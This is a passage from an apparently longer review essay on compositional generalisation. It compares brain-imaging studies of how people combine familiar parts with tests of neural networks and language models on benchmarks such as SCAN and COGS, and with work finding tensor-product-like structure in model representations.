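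There is better evidence that amnesic patients keep some of Hume's operations. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients with hippocampal damage to think about how events might have gone differently. The patients could take a situation apart, add and recombine elements, and change the order of events about as well as controls. If the hippocampus matters for imagination, it probably matters for fitting parts into a scene, not for every kind of recombination.

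### Tea jelly

Brain recordings can show whether people reuse the brain activity for familiar parts when they think of something new. *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment with 13 invented foods. Each combined two familiar foods that people hadn't tasted together, such as tea and jelly, or avocado and raspberry. Nineteen people saw the invented foods but didn't taste them. They learned abstract shapes that stood for some of the foods and their ingredients. Then, in the scanner, they imagined each food when its shape appeared.

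The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. A region usually responds less when the same thing activates it twice in a row. The hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead, responded less to tea jelly just after tea than just after avocado. Thinking of tea jelly therefore seems to involve some of the same brain activity as thinking of tea.

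This effect faded after the first third of the experiment. It was also weaker in the hippocampus of a second group, who had tasted each new food once. People may imagine a new food by combining its ingredients only until they have a separate memory of the whole, even if that memory comes from imagining it repeatedly.

But the experiment doesn't show that people combined the ingredients by a rule. Someone who merely associated tea jelly with tea and with jelly would probably produce the same result. The method also can't distinguish tea-flavoured jelly from jelly dissolved in tea, which have the same ingredients in different roles.

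### Adding and subtracting silhouettes

Schwartenbeck and colleagues therefore used objects whose parts have positions. They trained 30 people to build silhouettes from nine blocks, placed side by side or on top of each other. The blocks can go together in at least six trillion ways, so nobody could have learned all the arrangements. In the scanner, the participants saw new silhouettes and worked out how to build them.

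Suppose the brain has one pattern of activity for block W on top and another for W underneath. The pattern for "W on X" might then be the sum of the patterns for W on top and X underneath. If so, the patterns for whole silhouettes should obey this equation:

(W on X) − (Y on X) + (Y on Z) = (W on Z)

The two copies of "X underneath" cancel out, as do the two copies of "Y on top", leaving W on top and Z underneath. The researchers calculated the left side from the scans and checked whether it resembled the pattern for W on Z more than the pattern for Z on W. Both silhouettes contain the same blocks, so a code that ignored position would match them equally well.

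The calculated pattern was closer to the correct silhouette in the medial prefrontal cortex. For silhouettes made of two single blocks, the same was true in the front part of the hippocampus. The evidence for these effects is modest, since chance alone would produce such results between 2% and 5% of the time. The researchers found no reliable effect for silhouettes made of larger chunks analysed separately. Even so, this is better evidence of composition than the tea jelly result, because the code depends on where each part goes.

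### Trying out arrangements

fMRI is too slow to follow the steps of such a construction. Schwartenbeck and colleagues recorded another 20 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields many times a second. This version had four blocks, each with its own texture. One block appeared in every silhouette, two of the others varied, and the fourth was absent.

The researchers first recorded people's brain activity as they looked at each block and trained a computer program to recognise the patterns. They then ran the program on recordings of people working out a silhouette. Patterns for different blocks followed each other quickly, most clearly at gaps of 60 and 170 thousandths of a second. These sequences resemble replay in rats, in which cells that each fire at a particular place fire in order while the rat rests or plans a route.

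From about 0.2 to 1.6 seconds after the silhouette appeared, sequences ran from every other block, including the absent one, to the constant block. Sequences that linked the two varying blocks became detectable slightly later. From 1.6 seconds on, sequences ran to the constant block only from a block that touched it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues conclude that each sequence is a guess about the arrangement, and that people rule out wrong guesses as they go.

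The late narrowing fits this interpretation well, but the order of the earlier steps is less certain because the first two kinds of sequence began less than a tenth of a second apart and each measurement averaged over a full second. The recordings come from sensors outside the head, so they don't by themselves show that the sequences originate in the hippocampus. If the interpretation is right, it begins to fill a gap in Hume's account, which describes operations for joining parts but not how the mind finds out which parts to join.

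### Cyan plus crab

Liang, Klein-Flugge and Summerfield (2025), in *Neural Mechanism of Compositional Generalization*, scanned people doing a version of Dekker and colleagues' task, in which an animal's colour and shape determine where it belongs on the screen. Of 56 participants, 41 generalised to animals they hadn't practised. In these 41, the researchers tested whether the pattern of brain activity for a new animal, such as a cyan crab, was the sum of the patterns for cyan and for crab.

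In the full report, *Distinct roles of hippocampus and neocortex in symbolic compositional generalization*, Liang, Glitz and colleagues (2026) found such sums in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, in the posterior parietal cortex towards the back of the head, and in the primary visual cortex. The colours and shapes kept distinct patterns in the prefrontal region, while the patterns in the other two regions formed something like a map, arranged by where the animals belonged on the screen.

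The sums in those two regions may appear because the answer is a location on a map, not because the brain assembled it from parts. If an animal belongs two steps to the right and three steps up, any code for its location can be written as a horizontal part plus a vertical part, so a person who had memorised every location separately could have the same code. The prefrontal result is harder to explain this way, because its patterns weren't arranged along the axes of the map.

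The hippocampus kept the visual attributes separable, which would help people pick out the colour or shape they needed. In the earlier analysis, it did not represent the new animals as sums, whereas in the silhouette experiment the front of the hippocampus did show an additive code. The tasks may explain the difference, since a silhouette's parts fit together in space but a crab's colour has no position relative to its shape.

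### Networks that learned the rules first

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) compared people's brain scans with neural networks trained on the same tasks. Each task combined a logical rule, a sensory rule and a finger. For example, people might have to press with the left index finger if two stimuli were both red. With four options for each part, there were 64 tasks. People practised four that together used every rule. They got 88% right on those and 84% right on the 60 new tasks, where guessing would give 25%.

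The researchers measured whether changing one rule shifts brain activity in the same direction whatever the other rules are. If *p* is the pattern of activity for a task, they compared two differences:

*a* = *p*(both, red) − *p*(either, red)

*b* = *p*(both, vertical) − *p*(either, vertical)

The finger stays the same throughout. If each pattern is a sum of one part per rule, the second rule's part cancels in each line and *a* equals *b*. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two differences, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In regions with reliable scores, the averages were 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for fingers. Noise lowers such scores, but these are far below the 1 that perfect sums would give.

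The networks trained on simpler exercises before the full task. Some taught single rules, such as which output goes with "left index", and others taught pairs of rules.

| Earlier training | Correct with no practice on the full task | Correct on new tasks after practising four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 29% |
| Single rules | 32% | 58% |
| Pairs of rules | 71% | 87% |
| Both | 92% | – |

Learning the parts helped a network little if it had never combined any. This suggests that a system may also have to learn how to combine its parts. People already have years of such practice. But the researchers had to design the exercises around the rules, so the networks didn't learn on their own how to divide up the task.

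Networks with earlier training also had higher scores for parallel differences. During training, these scores rose with accuracy on unseen tasks (a correlation of 0.88). Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel codes directly help the network generalise. That is plausible, but almost anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. Disrupting the codes and seeing whether accuracy falls would give stronger evidence.

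The brain and the networks had a similar layout. Codes for sensory rules were most parallel in sensory regions and in the networks' first layer, codes for logical rules in association regions and the middle layer, and codes for fingers in motor regions and the last layers. This similarity is only weak evidence that people and networks solve the task in the same way, because any system that turns stimuli into finger movements may need these kinds of information in roughly this order.

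### Other ways to get a sum

A sum of patterns suggests that the brain reuses its codes for parts, but not necessarily that it applies a rule. A region with some cells that respond to cyan and others that respond to crabs would produce a sum whenever a cyan crab appeared, even if nothing else in the brain used that sum. It would help to know whether the sums are missing in people who fail to generalise, but the 2025 analysis of the coloured animals concentrated on those who succeeded.

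Even a sum that includes positions can lose track of which block is on which. If two stacks stand side by side, W on X and Y on Z, the sum combines the patterns for W on top, Y on top, X underneath and Z underneath. W on Z and Y on X would give the same sum. This is the binding problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised against networks with units for roles. The scanned silhouettes contained only one pair of blocks or chunks, so the experiment couldn't show how the brain tells such arrangements apart.

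Experiments with word parts come closer to testing for a rule, because the order of the parts matters. Zheng, Garvert and colleagues (2023) trained 43 people on the meanings of invented compound words and scanned their brains as they worked out the meanings of new ones. The researchers had predicted that the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus would represent the rule for combining the parts. Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead report rule representations in frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain. People may use different brain systems to assemble words than to assemble scenes and silhouettes.

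We also can't learn much from the sums about whether the parts are perceptual. The networks in Ito and colleagues' experiment received only lists of 28 numbers, one of which indicated "red", and they still developed parallel codes. Codes for words inside language models can also add up. In people, the logical rules had parallel codes too, although "either" and "neither" don't refer to anything people can see. These results fit Fodor's word-like symbols at least as well as Hume's images.

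The replay experiment offers more support for Hume, because the program learned to recognise the blocks from recordings of people looking at them. The brain activity it detected as people worked out a silhouette must therefore have resembled their activity when they see a block. But seeing a block made of bricks may also bring to mind the word "bricks", and the program could have detected activity related to the word. Training the program on recordings of people hearing the blocks' names would help to distinguish between these explanations, since it should then be much harder for the program to detect a code for how the blocks look.

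## How neural networks handle new combinations of learned rules

Anyone who knows the word "twice" and learns a new verb, "to dax", can immediately follow the instruction "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks can do this. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were then the usual design for machine translation.

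When a random fifth of the commands was left out of the training data, the best network translated 99.8% of the missing commands correctly. In a harder version, the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every kind of combination. The best network translated only 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" correctly, although it had been trained on "jump" alone about 10,000 times.

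Accuracy was much higher, at 90.3%, when the same test used "turn left" in place of "jump". The action for "turn left" also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had practice at using it in longer sequences, which it didn't have with the action for "jump". When Lake and Baroni added combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 examples and 88.4% with 32, whereas someone who had learned the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed any.

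One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left", so even the success with "turn left" did not look like rule use.

### Practising on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, later got much better results by changing the training. Their network was a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relates every word in its input directly to every other word. The task was the one with "fep", "blicket" and "kiki" that people had already done, in which each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. Training used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each small task, or episode, went like this:

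1. A program makes up a language with four colour words and three function words, such as one that repeats the colour before it three times. The network never receives these rules.
2. The program uses the rules to produce 14 example instructions with their answers, and 10 new instructions.
3. The network receives all the examples and one new instruction as a single long input, and outputs a row of colours.
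4. The training procedure compares this output with the target answer and slightly adjusts the network's weights.

The next episode has a different language, in which "dax" may mean blue instead of red, or may be a function word. Memorising meanings therefore doesn't help, and the network has to work them out from the examples in its input. Its weights stay fixed after it has trained on 100,000 such languages, so it learns any new language entirely while processing the input.

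Lake and Baroni wanted the network to be both accurate and humanlike, so for some of the training instructions they replaced the correct answer with the kind of mistake people make, at about the rate people make it. The table compares the results.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers when the row was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
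| Errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that failed to swap the two sides | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's figures come from sampling its answers in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. When the network from the best training run always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes on this task.

The similar errors are weaker evidence than the similar accuracy, because the network was trained to make them. A symbolic model given the correct rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The comparison therefore shows that an ordinary network can match people's performance on this task, but not that the two work the same way.

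Meta-learning also nearly solved the problem with "jump". Lake and Baroni varied what the command words meant from one episode to the next, which cut the error rate on new combinations with "jump" to 0.22%, from 99.27% for the same design with ordinary training. But the network still got every command wrong when the answer was longer than those in the training data. It also failed on new sentence structures in COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode is like the practice episodes, but doesn't by itself let a standard network handle kinds of episode it hasn't practised.

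### Behind a score of 95%

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a new copy of this network, which got 95.2% of the instructions right in 200 languages it hadn't practised. But in 178 of those languages, the three function rules had a combination of forms the network had already seen in training, and only the words were new. Most of the practice instructions were also short, and about three-quarters used at most one function. The benchmark therefore mainly tested whether the network could attach new words to familiar patterns.

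Willkomm and colleagues then varied the length of the instructions. Accuracy fell from 98.4% for two words to 64.5% for eight, although the training data included instructions of up to eight words. It was 16.3% for nine words and below 1% for ten. The network also had difficulty with instructions that contained no functions. When given eight colour words that were not all the same, it only had to output the colour for each word in turn, and it did this correctly 64% of the time.

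The network also did much better on some unfamiliar rules than on others. One set of rules arranged two colours in a row of seven, in patterns that had occurred in training only with other forms of rule. The network applied these rules correctly 95% of the time, about as often as the familiar ones. When a function word came before the colour it applied to, as in "fep dax" instead of "dax fep", the network got only 45% of new instructions right, although it could reproduce 91% of the examples that showed the rule.

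In a further test, the examples never showed "dax" alone, but together they implied that it meant blue followed by yellow. When the network was given "dax" alone, it always answered with one colour, as it had for every colour word in training. This happened even in the 328 of 1,000 episodes in which it reproduced every example correctly. Someone who had worked out the meaning of "dax" from those examples would presumably give both colours.

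### Two halves right and the whole wrong

The most striking failures involve chains of two rules. Call the function words f and g, and write colours in place of the invented colour words. The examples show that f swaps whatever stands on its two sides, while g keeps the order. They also show that g applies before f, much as we multiply before we add. The correct answer to "red f green g blue f yellow" then takes three steps:

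1. g joins green and blue without changing their order, which gives green blue.
2. The first f swaps red with this pair, which gives green blue red.
3. The second f swaps these three with yellow, which gives yellow green blue red.

Willkomm and colleagues gave the network this kind of instruction both whole and as two separate halves, always with the same 14 examples. When they gave it the second half, they included the correct answer to the first.

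| Instruction | Correct answer | How often the network was right |
|---|---|---|
| red f green g blue | green blue red | 100% |
| green blue red f yellow | yellow green blue red | 98.8% |
| red f green g blue f yellow | yellow green blue red | 0% |

These figures come from 5,000 sets of three instructions. In about 80% of its answers to the full instruction, the network reversed the whole row and gave yellow blue green red, which would be correct if g were another f. It answered chains with three f's perfectly, so neither the length nor the number of functions explains the failure. When f and g were swapped, so that two g's surrounded an f that applied first, the network got both halves right every time but the whole chain right only 2.6% of the time. Other mixed chains were easier, with accuracy between 26% and 99%. Lake and Baroni's published network that was never trained on human-like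 mistakes had the same trouble with the two hardest chains, so training on such mistakes didn't cause it.

Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network recombines, in that it puts new words into patterns it has practised, but doesn't compose, because it doesn't extract rules that it can apply to each other's results. This explains why the rows of seven colours were easy, since the network had practised producing such rows, and why moving a function word to the front was hard, even though that rule is simpler.

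This conclusion is limited because nobody has tested people on the same items. People made many mistakes in the original task, so they might find these chains hard too. But to match the network, they would have to solve both halves of a chain almost every time and never solve the whole chain. That seems unlikely for anyone who can write down the first answer and use it in the next step.

The other limit is that Lake and Baroni expected success only in episodes like those in training, so failures with nine-word instructions or misplaced function words don't contradict their claim. The decline between two and eight words and the failure with chains are harder to dismiss, because in both cases the lengths and the forms of the rules were within the range the network had practised. A defender could reply that long, mixed instructions were rare in training and that more practice with them would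 help. Willkomm and colleagues accept that it might, but say it could just add one more pattern the network has practised. Training the network on a much wider range of chains and then testing it on new kinds would show whether it still fails on those it hasn't practised.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found similar gaps in Lake and Baroni's published network. They tested it on 100 random instructions in the language that people had learned, using every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 right under every assignment, 25 under none and the other 24 under only some, though the choice of words and colours shouldn't matter. On one instruction, it was right 62% of the time when the newest colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

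In another test, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a network on functions that repeat a colour two, three, five, six, seven or eight times, but not four. The network then couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" from examples. This resembles Hume's missing shade of blue, but Hume expected the man to fill the gap. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people to fill in the missing number easily, but they haven't tested this either.

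They also argue that perfect behaviour wouldn't have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to know why nature produces only systematic minds. This reading of the original argument is fair, but it assumes that unsystematic minds are impossible, rather than just rare, among creatures with enough practice.

### Ordinary text as practice

Russin and colleagues propose that ordinary training gives large language models something similar to practice on 100,000 invented languages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Much of that text introduces something new and then uses it. For example, the rules of a board game may define a "scout" on the first page and then describe what happens when two scouts meet. A model predicts the later sentences better if it can use the definition in its input. Each document therefore works a little like an episode,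 and training on many documents could teach the model how to learn new words and combine them.

If this is right, nobody has to design the practice, and models should improve as they train on more varied text. It would also explain why a language model can learn a made-up word from a single prompt while its weights stay the same.

But pretraining doesn't guarantee success. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, well below people. That result is old, and one failure isn't enough to tell whether pretraining provides the wrong kind of practice or too little of it. Either way, the proposal doesn't resolve the problem that Willkomm and colleagues raise, because training on text could also teach a model to reuse patterns without extracting rules.

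### Language models in 2026

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) describes language models as able to solve tasks beyond human ability but still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. Other results from 2026 support this for smaller models.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on several tests that hold some combinations out of training. One method taught the models to imitate correct answers word by word, and two used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model based on its finished answer. The table gives the range of accuracy across both models and all three methods.

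| Test | Accuracy on held-out combinations |
|---|---|
| SCAN, longer rows of actions | 12–23% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "turn left" | 69–79% |
| COGS, sentences into logical formulas | 81–84% |
| CFQ, questions into database queries | 79–84% |

On longer sequences of actions, these models barely outperformed the best recurrent network of 2017, which scored 20.8%, even though they are far larger and were trained on a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning usually helped, but only by a few percentage points on most tests.

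Language models show a similar weakness in tasks on web pages. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model must complete a task on a page that combines familiar web components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%.

Some decline is inevitable, because each added component is another chance to make a mistake. If each component failed independently and equally often, a model that completed 97% of tasks with three components would complete about 92% with eight, and one that completed 85% would complete about 65%. The actual declines were much steeper. Combining many components therefore seems to cause additional failures, though longer pages and instructions may account for some of them. The paper's method, which provides the model with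 simpler learned environments, raised the success rate with eight components to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini.

These models are all small, so we can't infer from their scores how often the strongest models of 2026 fail. Testing the strongest models is also difficult, because their training data includes much of the internet and may already contain the supposedly new combinations, or even the test itself.

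Zhang and colleagues left part of the combining to a program around the model, called a harness. The harness stores a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. Each copy then gets a short problem of a familiar kind, even when the whole task is new. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the harness, its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short tasks in training, but much less of this carried over to the long ones.

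The harness also helped the model apply a method to a new subject. After training on groups of documents with similar writing styles, the model got better at finding similar maths problems. Both tasks require it to judge and rank many items.

This kind of success is partly symbolic, because the code passes exact results from one step to the next by explicit rules. But a neural network writes the code and divides the task into steps, much as a person who can do arithmetic works out a long sum on paper. The same approach would have solved the chain of two rules almost 99% of the time, if a program had passed the network's first answer on to the second half.

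### How the comparison with people stands

Longer problems are hard for people too, but these networks tend to fail on them by ending their answers too early. Lake and Baroni's network did slightly better than people when an answer was longer than any example in its input but still within the range of lengths used in training. When the correct answer was longer than eight colours, it almost always stopped at eight. Even when Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, it ended there with a probability of at least 98%. The recurrent networks of 2017 also tended to stop too early. Forcing the best one to produce the right number of actions raised its accuracy on long commands from 20.8% to 60.2%. It could therefore produce later actions correctly more often than its usual answers showed, but it still made many mistakes.

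People seem to need much less data than networks, since they learned each function in the invented language from two examples. But adults bring decades of experience with language, and it's hard to say how many practice episodes that equals. People and networks differ more clearly in how they handle extra examples. Willkomm and colleagues trained a network on episodes with 15 examples, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when the number of examples at test rose from 25 to 40. Extra examples can tire people, but they don't usually make a rule harder to find.

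The variety of the training data may matter more than the amount. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) examines why networks do worse with new sentence structures than with new uses of words. In COGS, "hedgehog" may appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test, and networks usually get this right. But phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and networks usually fail when one becomes the subject. COGS has many nouns but very few ways of building a phrase around one. Adding more ways, such as with adjectives, improved networks' performance on the new structures. In more than 100 versions of SCAN, variety helped as much with structures as with words.

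This weakens the claim that Transformers are naturally bad at new structures and suggests why small tests can make them look worse than models trained on ordinary text. But it doesn't mean that enough data always solves the problem. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites some research in which more data and larger models led to success on unseen combinations once training covered enough cases, and other research in which coverage alone wasn't enough.

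The order of practice affects people and some networks in the same way. In Dekker and colleagues' task with coloured animals, people generalised more often after practising one feature at a time. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained beforehand by meta-learning also handled new animals in this task, and did better when the examples of each kind were grouped than when they were mixed. It did this by using the examples in its input, without changing its weights. But order can also affect networks in ways that seem to have no human counterpart. On one instruction, shuffling the examples raised the accuracy of Lake and Baroni's network from 46% to 64%.

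Fu and Liu found that when models trained by imitation got a new combination wrong, they tended to reproduce common patterns from their training data. People do something similar when they give one colour for each word. Willkomm and colleagues found the same mistake in networks that hadn't been trained on human errors. When a function word came first, these networks usually gave a colour for every word, including the function word. In the chains of two rules, nearly all the Transformers' errors had the right colours in the wrong order, and people who fail to swap the two sides of "kiki" also get the order wrong. Identifying the parts seems to be easier than arranging them, for both networks and people.

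People's mistakes are also regular enough for a network to learn. In their study of models that combine Bayesian rules with neural networks, Lake and colleagues trained a network on episodes from the invented languages and then on people's answers. It scored −344 at predicting other people's answers, where closer to zero is better. The score was −466 without training on human answers and −1,654 without training on the episodes. A model of how people do this task therefore needs both the rules and people's departures from them, but the rules improve its predictions far more.

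## Whether networks represent parts and roles internally

When a network gives the right colours in the wrong order, as it did with chains of two rules, researchers can't tell from the answer whether it ever recorded which part goes where. They have to look inside the network. It represents a word or a sentence as a vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of each node in a layer. The simplest way to represent a sentence would be to add up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (0, 3) and "chase" is (1, 1), then "cats chase dogs" is (3, 5). "Dogs chase cats" is also (3, 5), because the order of addition doesn't affect the sum.

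A network could avoid this by learning a separate vector for every word in every position, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) points out that a network would need a "hopelessly large" number of vectors for a natural language. It would also have to learn each new noun separately in every position, so it would have the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said human minds don't have.

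### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky (1990) proposed a solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It treats a sentence as a set of fillers (the words) in roles (the positions), and gives each filler and each role its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid of numbers called a tensor product. Adding the grids for all the pairs gives the representation of the whole sentence.

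For example, suppose the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Top row of the grid | Bottom row of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) | 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) |
| Dogs as object | 0 × (1, −1) = (0, 0) | 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3) |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | (2, 2) | (4, −2) |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | (2, −2) | (4, 2) |

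The two sentences now have different representations. To find the subject of the first one, we multiply each row by the subject role, number by number, and add up the results. The top row gives 2 + 2 = 4 and the bottom row gives 4 − 2 = 2. Halving these gives (2, 1), which is "cats". Doing the same with the object role gives (0, 3), which is "dogs". The other role's filler adds nothing to the result because multiplying the two roles in this way gives 1 − 1 = 0. We halve the results because multiplying either role by itself gives 2.

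This works less well when the roles are more alike. If the object role were (1, 0), reading with the subject role would give (2, 2.5), which is "cats" plus half of "dogs". Reading with (0, 1) would still give exactly "cats". Smolensky proved that an exact reading is always possible if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With two numbers per role, only two roles can meet this condition, so adding a verb role would require a third number. When there are too many roles, the fillers start to blend into each other, and the errors grow gradually.

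The roles also have to be specific enough to keep clauses apart. If there were only one subject role and one object role, the sum for a sentence with two clauses wouldn't show which subject goes with which object. This is the same objection Fodor and Pylyshyn raised to units for roles. Roles such as "subject of the first clause" solve the problem, and they can themselves be tensor products of simpler roles, so the network doesn't have to learn each one from scratch.

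### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

Smolensky's method was a proposal for designing networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at something similar through training. They tried to reproduce each network's vectors with this formula:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. W and b turn the grid into a vector of the right length, and can stretch, rotate and shift it. The test had three steps:

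1. The researchers guessed which roles the network used, such as positions in a list.
2. A program searched for the values of f, r, W and b that brought E as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. The researchers put E into the network in place of its own vectors and checked whether it still gave the right answer.

Success isn't guaranteed, because the formula is quite restrictive. For example, if the roles are positions counted from the left, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ. The brain-scan study of people building silhouettes tested an equation of the same kind.

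The researchers first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The formula worked best when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. With the formula's vectors, the networks were right at least 97% of the time on average in all 12 combinations of design and task. The formula did badly when it gave every letter the same role, and also when it defined a letter's role by its neighbours. The neighbour version had 729 roles to adjust, compared with 21 for the version that counted from both ends, so the success wasn't just due to having more numbers to fit.

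McCoy and colleagues studied the vector that each of seven language models produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's version of the vector instead. It reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly. With more complex sentences, it was more accurate using the formula's version than the original vector. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. The researchers infer that the model's vectors follow the formula with some noise, which the formula removes. Because a separate network reconstructed the sentences, the results show that the vectors contain the information, but not that the language models use it.

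They therefore ran a fuller test on GPT-OSS, in which they replaced its vectors in all 25 layers, except at the parts of the prompt that never changed, and let the model itself produce the answers. The table shows how well it did with its own vectors.

| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out sums such as 7 + −6 × 3 | Above 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
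| Computer code | Predict the result of a short program | Above 96% |
| Language | Make an active sentence passive | 94% |
| Language | Change the past tense to the present | Above 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | Above 96% |

With the formula's vectors, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of these figures on every task. The formula worked best when its vector for each word also included information about all the earlier words, with roles suited to the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

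### Moving an adjective

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to change one part of a sentence inside the model. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the tensor product for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model should then respond as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, including swapping numbers in a sum and moving letters between lists in a program, edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average.

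Perhaps such edits only change a word's place in the line, and not its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers compared two edits that both moved an adjective from fifth word to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognized the librarian" became "The dancer behind the tutor recognized the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognized the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" became "The dancer recognized the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

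If only position mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. In eight tests with pairs like this, the edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were meant for, and between 0% and 61% of the time on the others. Grammatical role therefore matters, but some mismatched edits worked often enough to suggest that position sometimes matters too.

These results don't rule out separate vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", because a large enough formula can imitate those too. The researchers therefore fitted the formula again without certain pairs. For example, they might leave out "doctor" as a subject but include "doctor" in other roles and other nouns as subjects. If the model had an unrelated vector for each pair, the formula could not predict the missing ones from the rest. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this on a network they had built with a random vector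 for each pair. The formula reproduced the pairs it was fitted on and failed completely on the others.

It mostly succeeded on GPT-OSS. In the trials the researchers used to choose the formula's setting, each example had two missing pairs, so a formula that placed everything else correctly would be right half the time by guessing. Accuracy was 94% for logic and 100% for code and all three language tasks, but 43% for arithmetic. Final tests with other missing pairs gave the same pattern. These examples had a more rigid form than those in the table, which may explain why accuracy on logic was above the model's usual 76%.

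Other researchers have found related structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) presents a way to read this kind of information out of language models. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) could identify who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full internal state of three models.

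This is strong evidence that networks keep parts and roles separable, at least in tasks that a simple program could also solve. It is weaker evidence for tensor products in particular, since several other ways of binding by multiplication are special cases of the same formula. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the networks' vectors end up with the structure of tensor products, not that the networks calculate them.

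### Good representations and failed combinations

After ordinary training in which "jump" appeared only by itself, networks failed on nearly all longer commands that contained it. A network that represented "jump" separately from its position should have been able to use it anywhere. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in its training.

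Their example is word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to its vector for "queen", though later researchers have questioned how well such sums work. The program looks up each word in a table, and training shapes each entry separately. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its entry would not fit the equation, even if other words fitted similar equations. The example shows that the explanation is possible, but it's less clear that the explanation applies to Transformers, which compute the vector for a sentence from words they have already learned.

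Researchers could test the explanation by withholding combinations from the network as well as from the formula. They could train a network on commands in which "jump" occurs only by itself, fit the formula to those commands, and use the formula to calculate a vector for "jump twice". This should be practical, because in 2020 Soulos, McCoy and others fitted such formulas to networks trained on these commands. If the explanation is right, the network's own vector for "jump twice" should differ from the calculated one, and swapping in the calculated one might produce the right answer. If the two vectors match and the answer is still wrong, the problem is how the network uses the vector. This may also explain the failures on chains of rules, since a network could record every word's position correctly and still apply the rules wrongly.

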